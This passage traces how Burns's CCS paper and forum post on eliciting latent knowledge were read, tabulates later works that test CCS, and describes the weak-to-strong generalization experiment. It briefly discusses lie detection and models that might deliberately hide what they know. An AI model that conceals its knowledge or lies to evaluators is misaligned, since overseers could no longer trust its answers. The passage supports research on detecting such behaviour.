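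There is less evidence against the post. In its ambitious opening summary, Burns writes that researchers may be able to recover "superhuman beliefs" with no supervision at all. His list of what the paper doesn't show comes much later, after sections on the problem, the methodology and his intuitions. Many people read only the summary of a post, and anyone who did so here would have seen his hopes without the limits he put on them. None of the surviving comments shows that a particular reader did this.

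One discussion under the post shows that readers didn't always heed the warnings. The group that wanted to apply CCS to inverse scaling suspected that larger models get better both at representing truth and at imitating people. In its proposal, the group assumed that the probe already measured truth, although Burns had warned in the post that it might not distinguish truth from what a human would say.

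The Twitter thread could have spread the same impression more widely, because it left out the warning about human opinion. A personal notes page dated 7 December 2022, the day the preprint appeared, gives one example of how readers shortened the work. It reproduces the abstract under two introductory sentences, a question about how to tell whether a model's statement is true when human evaluators can't easily tell, and an answer that "we" can identify true and false text from unlabeled activations. The "we" suggests that the sentences come from the authors' own announcement, possibly the thread.

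Each sentence is defensible by itself, but together they sound like a claim to have solved the problem for statements that people can't check, when every dataset in the paper contains questions that people can answer. The paper connects the same motivation and result, but it has room to describe the datasets in between. The notes page shows what circulated, but not how its owner understood the sentences or what anyone believed.

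The post came out several days after the paper, so the first impressions of CCS must have formed without Burns's list of caveats, which nobody outside his circle could yet have read. People who read only the post saw the caveats but got little explanation of the method.

Reading more carefully didn't always help. *My Reservations About Discovering Latent Knowledge* accepted Burns's emailed answer about strange features, but defined "truth-like" as giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, a definition that human opinion also satisfies. High accuracy had answered the question about strange features, and it made the question about familiar ones, such as human opinion, seem less urgent, though no one said so.

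### Which text later researchers took up

Later work is further evidence of which account of CCS lasted. The table covers eleven works from 2023 to 2026 that test CCS, explain its results or try to improve on it. They are a small, hand-picked sample that favors detailed criticism over passing mentions. The third column is based on the claims each work examines, not its reference list, so it can't show how often researchers cite the post. The last column gives each work's description of what CCS is meant to find, whether or not the work concludes that CCS finds it.

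| Work | Year | Whose claims it takes up | What CCS is supposed to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger | 2023 | Paper and post | The model's belief |
| Emmons | 2023 | Paper | Correct answers |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | 2023 | Paper | Truth |
| Bashkansky and colleagues | 2023 | Paper | Truth, as a check on lying |
| Fry and colleagues | 2023 | Paper | Correct answers |
| Angsten and Hays | 2023 | Paper | Correct answers |
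| Farquhar and colleagues | 2023 | Paper and post | Knowledge |
| Laurito and colleagues | 2024 | Paper | Knowledge |
| Schouten and Bloem | 2025 | Paper | The main contrast between the two texts |
| Wen and colleagues | 2025 | Paper | Knowledge |
| Canavan and colleagues | 2026 | Paper | Factual accuracy |

Only two of the eleven take up claims that Burns made in the post. Roger disputed his estimate of how much information researchers would need to choose the right feature, and Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind disputed his prediction that there would be few candidates. Roger wrote for Forum readers, and Farquhar and colleagues presented their paper to them. The other nine deal with questions that a reader of the paper alone could have asked, such as whether the loss matters, whether the method really avoids labels, and what happens with different data.

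This division results partly from what each text contains. Researchers can rerun the paper's experiments on an ordinary computer, but they can't test the post's predictions about GPT-n. Even so, the post's warning about human opinion concerned how to interpret experiments that people were already running. In this sample, only Farquhar and colleagues turned that warning into an experiment, using Alice's opinions in place of a typical person's. Researchers who read papers but not forums probably learned of the problem from them or from Levinstein and Herrmann rather than from Burns.

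The words in the last column mean different things. A method that finds correct answers only needs to agree with a dataset. To find a model's belief, it has to agree with the model even when the model is wrong, and to detect a lie, it must also compare that belief with what the model says. The paper measured whether the method found correct answers and discussed the other two aims, so later authors could adopt whichever aim suited their project without contradicting the paper.

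The titles of the follow-up papers Chan listed vary in the same way. Levinstein and Herrmann wrote about a "lie detector", and Farquhar and colleagues about "knowledge discovery". Marks and Tegmark (2023) called their paper *The Geometry of Truth*, and Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked in *Cognitive Dissonance* why a model's outputs disagree with its "internal representations of truthfulness". Chan noted that Marks and Tegmark, like Roger and the DeepMind team, found CCS very dependent on the prompt in models that generate text. Lower sensitivity to wording, as claimed in the original CCS paper, had looked like one of the method's practical advantages.

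None of the eleven works presents CCS as a solution to ELK. EleutherAI comes closest, since its work on improving CCS was part of a project named after ELK. Chan described CCS as a method for the easier, average-case version of ELK, much as Burns does in the post.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Burns complained in the post that he had no good way to test whether a method recovers superhuman knowledge. He also wrote that he could think of at least a few reasonable strategies for checking whether an alignment method works where humans can't supervise it. He described only one, using unsupervised methods, and said he might discuss the others later.

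A year after the post, Burns was the lead author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that used another strategy. It replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and the superhuman system with a larger one, then tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed answers would copy the flaws or use what it had already learned.

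The experiment has three stages. The researchers first train the weak model on correct answers to a task, which makes it a fairly good but fallible supervisor. They then have it label new examples, and train the strong model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the strong model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done. They report the share of the difference that the weakly supervised model recovers:

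$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

For example, suppose the weak supervisor is right on 60% of the test questions, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. A model that imitated the supervisor perfectly would score 60% and recover none of it. Christiano similarly estimated what fraction of the gap between zero-shot prompting and logistic regression CCS had closed.

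This setup supplies much of what Burns had found missing. The researchers have correct answers that the supervisor lacks, so they can tell whether the strong model has surpassed its supervisor or only learned to predict the supervisor's answers. Nobody could check this on questions beyond human ability, and the datasets in the CCS paper didn't allow it either.

The strong models consistently did better than their supervisors. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and an extra loss term, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The extra term rewards the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. It resembles the confidence term in CCS, but it is used alongside labels and adjusts the whole model instead of a small probe. Results were much weaker on reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people will prefer.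 This was discouraging because reward modeling is central to training with human feedback.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also departs from the post, where Burns argued for avoiding human judgments altogether. Its method starts from unreliable labels, which is closer to Christiano's view that researchers should use whatever labels they have, and that success depends on how easily the model's knowledge can be brought out. The paper doesn't settle their disagreement, since it doesn't test CCS or a comparable label-free method on GPT-4.

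Burns, Izmailov and colleagues list CCS among earlier experimental work on ELK, and describe their own setup as a general way to study ELK and honesty. Their description of CCS is closer to the one Burns gave Forum readers than to the one in the CCS paper. The more specific link between their experiment and Burns's complaint about missing evaluations is an inference from how closely the experiment fits the complaint.

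Among the limits of their work, they also discuss a version of the worry about human opinion that Burns raised in the post but left out of the CCS paper. A superhuman model trained on human text would be very good at predicting what people think, so it might imitate human errors much more easily than a strong model imitates a small model's errors. Success with weak supervisors could then make the problem look easier than it is. They also point out that today's models may have seen people answer similar questions in their training text, but nobody will have written down the answers to superhuman questions. This recalls Burns's worry about MuZero.

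The experiment does not address his other complaint about evaluation. The small models make honest mistakes, and the large ones have no reason to hide what they know, so the results provide little evidence about a model that lies deliberately. Burns later returned to training without labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. In the blog-post task, researchers again had correct answers that human judges often missed.
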